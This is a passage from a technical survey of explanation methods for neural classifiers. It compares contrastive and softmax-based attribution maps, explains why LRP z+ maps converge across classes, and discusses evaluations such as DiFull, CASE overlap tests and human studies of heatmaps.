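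Binary cross-entropy, the loss for such outputs, penalises a network for raising the logits of absent classes. Gairola and colleagues expected this to push probes towards class-specific features, and their results fit. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, replacing the softmax loss with binary cross-entropy raised LRP's score on the grid pointing game from 52% to 92% for one pretrained network, from 50% to 80% for another, and from 19% to 51% for a third. Gradient times input and GradCAM improved consistently only on an architecture built for interpretability. For three vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 points depending on the network and the method. The transformers' classification accuracy changed by about a point at most.

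These probes have different weights and make different predictions from the softmax probes, so their better scores partly reflect the change of classifier. This matters more for the method that Oh and Noh (2025) propose in *Beyond Softmax*. They copy the last layer of a trained network, fine-tune the copy with sigmoid outputs, and draw the heatmaps from it, while the original softmax layer still makes the predictions. The heatmaps therefore explain a classifier whose output is not used, and they help explain the original only to the extent that the two layers rely on the same features.

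Even with sigmoid outputs, explaining why a network answered husky and not wolf still requires comparing the two outputs. The husky output separates huskies from everything else, including cats and cars, and canine shape, which wolves also have, is useful for that.

### Subtracting the other classes

The obvious way to compare classes is to compute a feature's score for each class and subtract. Wang and Wang discuss three versions. Let sᵢ(k) be the score of feature i for the logit of class k, t the class to explain, and c the number of classes.

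- Mean contrast subtracts the average score over the other classes: sᵢ(t) − Σₖ sᵢ(k) / (c − 1).
- Runner-up contrast subtracts the score for the other class with the highest logit.
- Weighted contrast subtracts Σₖ αₖ sᵢ(k), where αₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

All the sums leave out class t, so the weights αₖ are the probabilities the classifier would give the other classes if t were not an option. In the husky example, the weight is 0.953 for wolf and 0.047 for cat.

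| Score for husky | Canine shape | Blue eyes | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Husky logit, 10 added to all brightness weights | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Runner-up contrast | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.19 | 1.95 | 0 |

Adding 10 to the brightness weights does not change the three contrasts, because each subtracts the same amount that was added. However, they do not all rank the same feature first. Mean contrast ranks canine shape above blue eyes because it gives the cat and wolf classes equal weight, although the classifier gave "cat" a probability of less than 1%.

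Mean contrast, used in a variant of relevance propagation called contrastive LRP, hardly changes the ordinary scores when there are many classes. Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast GradCAM maps for 200 species of bird were almost the same as ordinary GradCAM maps, since positive and negative scores from the other species largely cancelled. Runner-up contrast ignores all but one of the other classes, and for the two leading classes it returns the same map with the signs reversed. In one bird photograph, weighted contrast showed that the head counted more towards the third most probable species than towards the first, but runner-up contrast did not.

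### The gradient of the softmax probability

One can get weighted contrast without computing a map for every class, because it is proportional to the gradient of the softmax probability. Raising the target's own logit slightly raises its probability at the rate p_t(1 − p_t), and raising another class's logit lowers it at the rate p_t pₖ. By the chain rule,

∂p_t/∂xᵢ = p_t(1 − p_t) · ∂f_t/∂xᵢ − Σₖ p_t pₖ · ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ,

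where the sum again leaves out t. The other classes share a total probability of 1 − p_t, so pₖ = (1 − p_t)αₖ, and a common factor comes out:

∂p_t/∂xᵢ = p_t(1 − p_t) · [ ∂f_t/∂xᵢ − Σₖ αₖ · ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ ].

The bracket is the weighted contrast of the logit gradients. In the husky example the factor is 0.109, and the gradients of the husky probability are 0.021, 0.213 and 0. The factor is the same for every feature of one input, so it can't change their order. The same result holds for gradient times input, and for GradCAM without its last step, which sets negative values to 0.

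The factor p_t(1 − p_t) affects comparisons across inputs. It is 0.25 when p_t is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p_t is 0.999, so a ranking that averages probability gradients over a dataset mostly reflects the images the classifier was unsure about. Explaining the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), avoids this because the gradient of the log-odds does not contain the factor.

Gradients of probabilities, like those of logits, are not fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss can change its gradients by any amount while barely changing its values. The loss gradients are also close to zero for confident predictions, so small irregularities left over from training can outweigh them.

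The proportionality does not hold for integrated gradients. Wang and Wang rely here on the equality between integrated gradients and gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. That equality holds for a logit because its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, but the gradient of a probability varies along that line because both p_t and the weights αₖ change.

The husky classifier can serve as a check because it has no biases. At the baseline, all three logits are 0 and all three probabilities are 1/3, so the cat is as likely as the wolf. Canine shape rules out the cat, and it receives most of its credit near the baseline. Integrated gradients of the husky probability are 0.19 for canine shape, 0.35 for blue eyes and 0 for brightness. Their sum, 0.54, equals the rise in probability from 0.33 to 0.88, as completeness requires. Canine shape scores more than half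 as much as blue eyes, compared with a tenth as much under weighted contrast.

The two methods can even rank the features differently. If blue eyes add only 0.5 to the husky logit instead of 2, the classifier still predicts husky, with a probability of 0.61. Weighted contrast then gives canine shape 0.19 and blue eyes 0.45, while integrated gradients of the probability give them 0.21 and 0.07. Both results are valid. Weighted contrast covers the alternative classes that have substantial probability for this photograph, while integrated gradients also count those that had substantial probability only near the baseline. This disagreement doesn't arise for a fixed difference, such as the husky logit minus the wolf logit. The weights on the logits never change, so the integrated gradients of the difference are exactly the difference between the integrated gradients of the two logits.

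### Wang and Wang's tests and their reproduction

Wang and Wang's first test on trained image classifiers used the gradients to change the input. For nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they moved every pixel very slightly in the direction given by the sign of its score, then measured the change in the target class's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy the most. Larger increases in the logit did not reliably come with larger increases in probability or accuracy.

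In their other main test, they blurred parts of each image. They used five datasets of similar-looking classes (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars) and only images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they computed a GradCAM map, then blurred everything except the regions with positive scores, or everything except those with negative scores. They then measured the class's probability relative to the other class's. This relative probability should rise when only the positive regions are kept and fall when only the negative ones are.

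*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated both tests with new code. The reviewers had to correct an equation for the pixel changes. After asking Wang and Wang, they also found that the limit on those changes had been three times the published value. In their version of the first test, weighted and runner-up contrast raised probability and accuracy, while ordinary gradients and mean contrast raised the logit. Their results for the birds are close to the originals, although they blurred equal areas under both maps to make the comparison fairer.

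| Class and regions kept | Original: start | Ordinary | Weighted | Reproduction: start | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second class, positive | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Top class, negative | 0.710 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, negative | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

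The bottom row is the most telling. Keeping only the regions that ordinary GradCAM scored as evidence against the second class made that class more probable. In the photograph of the seabird that the network took for a northern fulmar, blurring GradCAM's negative regions for "albatross" cut the albatross probability from 0.221 to 0.013, and blurring weighted contrast's negative regions raised it to 0.835. (Eriksson and colleagues point out that the original paper gives this bird the wrong label, which doesn't affect the comparison between maps.)

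These results give only limited support to contrast. Eriksson and colleagues call them very expected, since both tests measure the class probability and weighted contrast is a map of that probability. Ordinary gradients did better at raising the logit, which is the quantity they describe. The tests do establish that, in real networks, the features that contribute to one class differ from those that contribute to the difference between classes, and that they differ widely when two classes are close.

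When one class dominates, the difference between the ordinary and weighted maps mostly disappears. On bird images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class's probability started at 0.985. Keeping only its positive regions left it at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Keeping only negative regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the other classes are then all improbable and their scores tend to cancel in the weighted sum. They also found that gradients were larger for classes with larger logits, so the dominant class's scores outweighed what remained of the others' scores.

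The reproduction extended the method to vision transformers. Most contrastive GradCAM maps had no visible relation to the picture. A method that multiplies the network's attention weights across layers worked better. In a picture with pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other.

### Competition between classes at each pixel

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) argue that many heatmaps look unspecific because of logits. Their remedy is to compute maps for several classes with any existing attribution method and make the classes compete at each pixel. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they report improvements for 18 attribution methods on seven network architectures, by up to a factor of two on standard benchmarks such as the grid pointing game. The factor of two is a maximum and doesn't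 indicate the typical gain.

*Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, an earlier draft by the same authors, gives the full procedure. At each pixel, the method applies a softmax to the chosen classes' scores, divided by 0.1 to sharpen the differences. It then multiplies the target class's score by its softmax share, and deletes the pixel unless that share is at least 0.01 above an equal split among the classes.

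When applied to the raw scores for all three classes in the husky example, the procedure gives canine shape and blue eyes 2 each and removes brightness. It keeps canine shape because husky and wolf each have half of the total and cat has none, so husky's share is above an equal three-way split. If the chosen classes are only husky and wolf, half is exactly an equal split, and the procedure removes canine shape. This behaviour is deliberate, because Walter and colleagues want to keep features that closely related classes share, which subtraction would remove. But the map depends heavily on which classes the analyst includes.

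In the draft's grid experiment, the set consisted of the four classes in the grid. The procedure therefore used information about what else was in the picture, which an ordinary map doesn't use. On 12,500 grids and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the share of attribution in the correct quarter rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for GradCAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. For guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, it rose from 0.35 to 0.89. A uniform map would score 0.25. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with several objects each, the average gain was only 0.04.

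The draft also includes a test of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. The test adds pixels back to a degraded image in order of their scores and measures how well the network recovers its prediction. GradCAM's result rose slightly on the ResNet, from 0.73 to 0.74, and fell on a vision transformer, from 0.54 to 0.51. Localisation improved, but this test gave little additional evidence that the network used the highlighted pixels.

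Other results favour logits for localisation. Wang and Wang concluded that maps of logits locate objects better, while maps of probabilities show contrasts better. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, GradCAM and its relatives work best on probabilities, while gradient-based and integration-based methods work best on logits, and the gap narrows as the number of classes grows. Differences between the test images probably explain part of the conflict. In a grid of images from four classes, another class's features lie in the wrong cell, so removing them from the map improves the score. In a picture of a single husky, the features it shares with wolves lie on the dog itself, so removing them leaves part of the dog unmarked.

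### Concepts that separate two classes

Contrast can also be applied to larger units than pixels. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) uses "concepts", which are patterns of hidden-unit activity that non-negative matrix factorisation extracts from many images of a class. The factorisation approximates each image's activations as a sum of ten such patterns, weighted by non-negative coefficients. The method then computes integrated gradients of the difference between two logits with respect to the ten coefficients, starting from zero. Because the difference is fixed, the complication with varying weights doesn't arise.

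A ResNet-50 often confused beagles with English foxhounds. One concept drawn from the beagle images ranked high for "beagle" but mattered little for the choice between the two breeds. Another concept from the beagle images counted strongly in favour of foxhound. A reader of an ordinary importance ranking could easily have taken both as evidence for beagle.

The method splits each score into the concept's effect on the target logit and the negative of its effect on the other logit. In the husky example, these parts would be 4 and −4 for canine shape, which sum to 0, and 2 and 0 for blue eyes. For beagle against foxhound, several important concepts had large effects on both logits that partly cancelled. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, a pair that the network confused less, more concepts raised the beagle logit without raising the ridgeback logit much.

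Visser and colleagues tested the rankings by removing two concepts at a time from the network's activations for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the concepts their scores ranked highest moved the difference between the logits further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. It also moved the difference further than an ordinary ranking based on unsigned scores for one class. This advantage was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class, but that part was almost guaranteed because the ordinary ranking could not identify these concepts. Visser and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, since ten patterns reproduce the activations only approximately.

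### Comparison with a counterfactual image

Changing the baseline also produces a contrast. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) starts from an image of one class and generates a counterfactual, a matching image that the classifier assigns to another class. An attribution method then compares the two images. Suppose the husky's counterfactual is a wolf with the same shape and brightness but brown eyes, coded as −1. With this wolf as the baseline, integrated gradients of the plain husky logit attribute 4 to blue eyes and 0 to canine shape and brightness, which are the same in both images.

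Having two images also makes it possible to test a map without grey or blurred patches. Eckstein and colleagues, who devised the method, swap the highlighted regions between the image and its counterfactual and check whether the classifier's prediction changes accordingly. In the example, pasting the wolf's eyes into the husky picture lowers the husky probability from 0.88 to 0.12, while swapping the shape or brightness changes nothing. A map passes if swapping a small region changes the predicted class.

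The test relies on the generator changing only the features needed to turn the husky into a wolf. If the generated wolf were also slightly darker, with a brightness of 0.9 instead of 1, brightness would score 0.1 for the husky logit, or 1.1 in the network with 10 added to each brightness weight. Its score for the difference between the husky and wolf logits would still be 0, so combining the counterfactual baseline with a contrastive output is safer.

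### Explanations that leak the class

Every method so far requires the analyst to choose a class, and this can bias what the reader sees. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. A method that selects features for a given class can make that class look more likely than it is, because the selection itself carries information about the analyst's choice.

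In the husky example, the scores for the wolf logit are 4, 0 and 1, so an explanation of "wolf" that displays the top two features includes canine shape and brightness but omits the blue eyes. With blue eyes set to 0, the husky and wolf logits are both 5, and each class has a probability of about 0.50. On the full photograph, the probability of "wolf" was 0.12. A reader who sees only the displayed features would think that the classifier gave the two classes about equal probability.

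Contrastive methods are just as vulnerable to this problem, and it raises their scores on the tests above. When Wang and Wang kept only the positive regions for the second most probable bird, its relative probability rose from 0.290 to 0.776. They count this as a success because the map found what favoured that bird. For Jethani and colleagues, the same number measures how much the selected regions would mislead someone who wanted to know what the whole picture supported.

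Jethani and colleagues propose choosing features that, on their own, keep the probabilities of all classes close to those given the full input. Such an explanation doesn't depend on a named class. For the husky, it would have to include the blue eyes, because the probabilities are far off without them. The two aims are compatible as long as the reader knows which one a map serves. A signed map that shows evidence both for and against "wolf" also leaks less than one that shows only the evidence for it.

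### How much contrast changes in text classifiers

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) question how much the distinction matters in practice. For *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, they fine-tuned three kinds of language model on four English text-classification datasets and scored the words with LRP, gradient times input and the size of the gradient. Contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed closely. People also marked the words that justified an occupation in short biographies, and they chose much the same words whether or not they had an alternative occupation to argue against. The models' explanations matched the human ones equally well in both settings.

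Attribution scores for one class and for the difference between classes can be expected to agree when a dataset has only two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. If training leaves the average weight over the classes near zero, the two logits are nearly opposite, so subtracting one from the other about doubles the scores without changing their order. Classifying occupations is a harder case because there are more than two classes, and "nurse" and "physician" share a lot of vocabulary.

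In the bird experiments, the maps differed sharply when the classifier gave a second species a probability above 0.1, but their positive regions hardly differed when one species dominated. These results suggest that disagreement is more likely on ambiguous inputs. Average agreement can therefore be high over a dataset of mostly confident predictions even if the maps differ greatly on the few ambiguous inputs, where people are most likely to ask why the model chose one class over another.

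## Attribution maps that barely change when the class is changed

Subtracting one class's map from another's is of little use if the two maps are nearly the same. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) drew four LRP maps for each of a set of ImageNet photographs, one for each of the three most probable classes and one for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical on all three image classifiers they tried. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

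Gu and colleagues used the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions, in every layer but the first. They thought the maps barely changed between classes because of the routes that relevance can take. Relevance reaches only units active in the forward pass, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small region, sends all of each region's relevance to the unit that supplied that value. These routes depend on the image, not the class, so the relevance of every class ends up on the same pixels.

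This explains which pixels receive relevance, but not why they receive it in the same proportions. Gradient times input runs through the same active units and pooling layers, but its maps change with the class.

### Products of non-negative matrices

A better explanation comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*. One step of the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix, rₗ = Zₗ rₗ₊₁, where the entry in row j and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit j. Over n layers,

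r₀ = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v,

where v contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for the others. The map for a class is therefore one column of the product, multiplied by the logit. Under the z⁺ rule no entry of any of these matrices is negative.

In an example with two pixels and two classes, every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The columns of the product and the ratio of the first pixel's score to the second's are as follows.

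| Layers | Column for class A | Ratio | Column for class B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 1.67 | (3, 2) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (13, 8) | 1.625 | (8, 5) | 1.6 |

Each new column is a mixture of the two old ones. For example, (5, 3) is twice (2, 1) plus once (1, 1). A mixture with positive weights has a ratio somewhere between the ratios of its ingredients, so the columns can only draw together. Here the gap shrinks six- to sevenfold with every extra layer, and both ratios approach 1.618. (In a real z⁺ matrix each column sums to 1. Rescaling the columns in this way changes the numbers but not the result.)

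In the limit, all the columns are multiples of a single vector c, so the product has rank one and equals cγᵀ for some vector γ. Multiplying it by v gives c(γᵀv), where γᵀv is a single number. The choice of class then affects only the overall size of the map, or its sign if the logit is negative. Software normally rescales heatmaps before drawing them, which removes the difference in size.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. The second condition matters for images. If every layer passed each unit's relevance to a single unit below, the matrices would be identity matrices, whose columns are orthogonal, and the classes would never mix. Similarly, a convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel mixes the channels at each position but not the positions, so the maps converge separately at each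 position. Larger kernels overlap and mix the positions too, though more slowly than fully connected layers do.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so how far a real network gets is a matter for measurement.

### Which methods converge

Sixt and colleagues propagated random relevance vectors down from the top of a network and tracked their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Under the z⁺ rule, the median similarity came within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image-similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Methods whose vectors converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

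The proof covers the z⁺ rule and its equivalents, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. For the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1, the evidence is experimental. That rule introduces negative entries, which allow the columns to keep different directions but don't guarantee it. Every power of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has perpendicular columns, but powers of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same entries as in the example above, apart from the signs. In the trained networks, the usual setting still converged. With α = 5, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and settings extreme enough to prevent it gave noisy maps.

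DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other where a weight is negative. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, because discarding negative gradients makes its backward pass non-linear. Its maps also stayed nearly the same when the researchers randomised the network's last layers.

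Gradient times input avoids this problem, and therefore so does LRP's basic rule. Integrated gradients, GradCAM, ablation and SHAP also avoid it, because they use either the true gradient or only the network's outputs. These methods can still give similar maps for different classes for other reasons.

According to Sixt and colleagues, few people had noticed this because pictures in the standard datasets contain objects of only one class. A map that marks the only object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

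### Contrastive LRP and composite rules

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP in response to their finding. It is the form of mean contrast from the previous section. It computes the usual map for the target class and a second map for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative values to zero. One version builds the opposite by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes, and another reverses the signs of the target's last-layer weights. LRP conserves relevance, so the two maps have the same total and need no rescaling. In the picture of the zebra and the elephant, the contrastive map for each class marked only that animal.

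The subtraction leaves only the difference that remains after convergence. In the example above, the first pixel receives 61.9% of the relevance for class A and 61.5% for class B after three layers. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, which the software then draws at full brightness. The remaining difference can be informative, as it evidently was for the zebra, but readers can't tell from the finished map how small it was.

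The measurements of contrastive LRP are less persuasive than its example maps. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it placed its strongest relevance inside the object's bounding box more often than ordinary LRP did. Gu and colleagues then covered a 9 × 9 patch at each map's highest point and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet the drop was 0.162 with ordinary LRP and 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive versions. On VGG16 the difference was smaller, with drops of 0.371 for ordinary LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced a larger drop on VGG16, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test therefore measures contribution to one class's score rather than class sensitivity.

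Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues accepted in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that LRP maps fail to distinguish between classes when one rule is applied throughout the network. As a remedy, they defended composite LRP, which users had already adopted after judging the maps by eye. It is the mix of rules mentioned earlier, with the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. Some versions add a "flat" rule near the input, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs. On a picture of a cat and a dog, maps made with a single rule marked the same areas for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog", while the composite maps separated the two animals.

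Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the bounding box of the class being explained. They used ImageNet and Pascal VOC, whose pictures may contain several classes. "Small" objects cover at most a quarter of the picture.

| Rule | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |
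| z⁺ rule throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Composite, α = 2, with flat rule | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |

On Pascal VOC, the z⁺ rule did much worse than either composite and worse than the noisy basic rule. On ImageNet, the three scored about the same over all objects. This would be expected if the z⁺ rule marks every object in the image, since that is rarely a mistake on ImageNet. But the experiments on the two datasets also used different networks, and the bounding-box score measures position, so it is only indirect evidence of class sensitivity. The direct evidence consists of examples in which two classes are explained on the same image.

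Sixt and colleagues examined composite LRP a year later and found that it only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, the basic rule prevents convergence in the fully connected layers, so the class can still affect how much relevance each region of the picture receives. Convergence begins where the alpha-beta rule takes over, so the class can change how bright a region is but not which details stand out within it. On ResNet-50, which averages over all positions just before its single fully connected layer, the composite rules did not stop the maps from converging across the whole picture.

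The two groups' findings are compatible. On VGG-16, composite LRP restores the coarse distribution of relevance, which is enough to tell a zebra from an elephant beside it. To tell a husky from a wolf, the maps would have to highlight different details of the same animal, and convergence removes those differences.

### Grids with disconnected cells

The grid pointing game tests coarse position on a larger scale, but its results are hard to interpret when two cells contain similar objects. If one cell holds a terrier and another a spaniel, the spaniel's fur may raise the "terrier" logit, and a method that marks the fur would then be correct about the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this ambiguity in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each cell of a two-by-two grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has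 its own classification head. The other three cells can't affect that head's output, so any attribution to them is an error. They also put images of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to deeper networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, with 2,000 maps per method in each test. GradCAM marked both corners on DiFull, although only one could influence the output. GradCAM gives each channel a single weight, so it highlights a pattern wherever it occurs, even in a cell where the gradient is zero. LayerCAM, a related method that weights each position separately, did not have this problem. Gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect.

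In the ordinary grid game, where the cells are connected, those two gradient methods did badly at the pixel level, in large part because of noise. When the researchers blurred the integrated-gradients maps for VGG19 with a wide enough filter, the maps located the right cell better than GradCAM did. Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions.

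LRP performed best in the grid game, with the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in nearly all the convolutional ones. This seems to contradict the convergence result. Rao and colleagues investigated this with the gamma rule, whose parameter γ sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. Setting γ = 0 gives the epsilon rule, and the z⁺ rule is the limit as γ grows. LRP located the cells poorly with γ up to 0.01 and well with larger values. Their explanation is that the z⁺ rule preserves the signs that relevance has when it leaves the last layers, so a cell with positive relevance for the class there still has positive relevance at the pixels.

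That explanation fits with convergence within each position, since the grid score depends only on which cell receives positive relevance, not on the details inside it. The good results on ResNet152 are more surprising, given what Sixt and colleagues found on ResNet-50, but the order of operations may explain them. In the grid experiments, the network classified each position before averaging the class scores, so relevance was already separated by position when it entered the convolutional layers.

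Rao and colleagues warn that one can rewrite a network without changing the function it computes, yet make LRP, particularly with the z⁺ rule, give high scores to pixels that have no influence on the output.

### Overlap between the first and second predicted class

GradCAM's maps for different classes can be hard to tell apart, even though GradCAM does not converge to rank one. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured this for GradCAM and four of its relatives, which differ mainly in how they weight the channels. They sampled 1,000 pictures per network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each picture, they drew maps for the two most probable classes and computed the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pictures by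 how far their overlap lies from 50% and compares the ranks of those below 50% with the ranks of those above. The p-values for ImageNet are below. A small value means that the overlap was reliably under 50%, and a value of 1 means that the overlaps were clearly above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
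| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The threshold is lenient, because two unrelated maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels. With hundreds of pictures, a method whose maps typically overlap by 45% could easily pass. The choice of pictures also makes high overlap more likely, since the network classified all of them correctly and the second class could have been very improbable.

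All six methods passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolution, where a typical class activates fewer than 20 channels. At the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where about 1,050 channels are active, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed. They conclude that the last convolution is highly selective for class. However, a DenseNet classifier also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, so a map of that one convolution leaves out much of the evidence the classifier uses.

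CASE is Williamson and colleagues' own method. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages the gradients of their logits with respect to the last layer's activations, and removes that direction from the target's gradient:

g⊥ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ,

where g is the target's gradient and ḡ the average of the other three. The remaining steps are those of GradCAM.

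Removing a direction, as CASE does, is different from subtracting the other classes' scores. In the husky example, the gradients for canine shape, blue eyes and brightness are (4, 2, 1) for husky and, on average, (2, 0.5, 1) for wolf and cat. CASE leaves values of 0.19, 1.05 and −0.90. If we add 10 to every class's brightness weight, which changes no prediction, the values become 1.92, 1.48 and −0.42, and canine shape overtakes blue eyes. The same shift did not change the contrasts in the previous section, because they use plain subtraction.

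Low overlap is also almost guaranteed for CASE, because it removes the direction shared by three classes, which will often include the second most probable class. Williamson and colleagues ran a more informative test of whether the pixels CASE picks matter to the network. They covered the top 5% and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. CASE beat AblationCAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and no method differed significantly from it on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147) produced larger drops than CASE (0.132). The paper's text also lists GradCAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the paper reports a smaller drop for it (0.102). The comparison did not include contrastive LRP or test whether covering the pixels marked for the second class lowers that class's probability.

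### Different evidence in the same place

A correct method can produce identical maps for two classes, because the classes can depend on different properties found at the same place. Suppose the last layer of a network has one channel for the colour of the eyes and another for their outline, both with the value 1 at the eyes. The colour channel adds 2 to the husky logit and nothing to the wolf logit, and the outline channel does the reverse. The maps for "husky" and "wolf" then both correctly show a 2 at the eyes.

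Any faithful map of this network would fail the overlap test. Subtracting one class's map from the other's pixel by pixel would not help, because the difference at the eyes is 2 − 2 = 0. CASE would leave both maps unchanged, since the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) are already orthogonal and have no shared direction to remove. The difference between the classes is lost when the method sums the channels, so only separate scores for each channel would reveal it.

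Similar maps for different classes are therefore not enough to show that an attribution method is faulty. There is further evidence against the z⁺ rule, since the derivation shows that its maps would be alike whatever the last layers had learned, and randomising those layers confirms this. DiFull provides further evidence against GradCAM by showing that it scores regions that cannot affect the output. The overlaps in the CASE study don't by themselves establish that a method is faulty. Low overlap doesn't show that a method works either, since adding different random noise to each class's map would also reduce the overlap.

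Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, studied what people can learn from maps that show only where the evidence is. They recruited 1,150 participants online and showed them pictures with a classifier's answers, adding heatmaps for most groups. The participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without heatmaps. In one task, the classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In another, it identified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third task used ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

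By the third session, participants who had seen no heatmaps correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had seen GradCAM maps. For leaves, accuracy was 79% without heatmaps and between 80% and 86% with the six attribution methods. On ImageNet, no method improved accuracy over the no-heatmap baseline across the three sessions combined.

Anyone who sees a heatmap highlight the snow can guess the husky classifier's rule. When a heatmap highlights an animal's face, the viewer still has to work out which property of the face mattered. Colin and colleagues found that scores for how hard it is to identify "what" drives a decision, and for how complex the map is, predicted the failures better than measures of faithfulness did. The three tasks also differed in other ways, including how often the classifier was wrong, so the comparison doesn't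 prove that heatmaps failed on ImageNet because they don't show the "what".

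## High scores for features that carry no information about the class

Classifiers also depend on features that carry no information about the class, so a viewer who correctly works out which property of a highlighted region mattered to the classifier can still be wrong about the data. The white card in the tomato photographs, for example, showed the colour of the lamp but not the ripeness of the fruit. Suppressor variables like this card often receive high attribution scores, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault in the methods.

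### A model that subtracts noise

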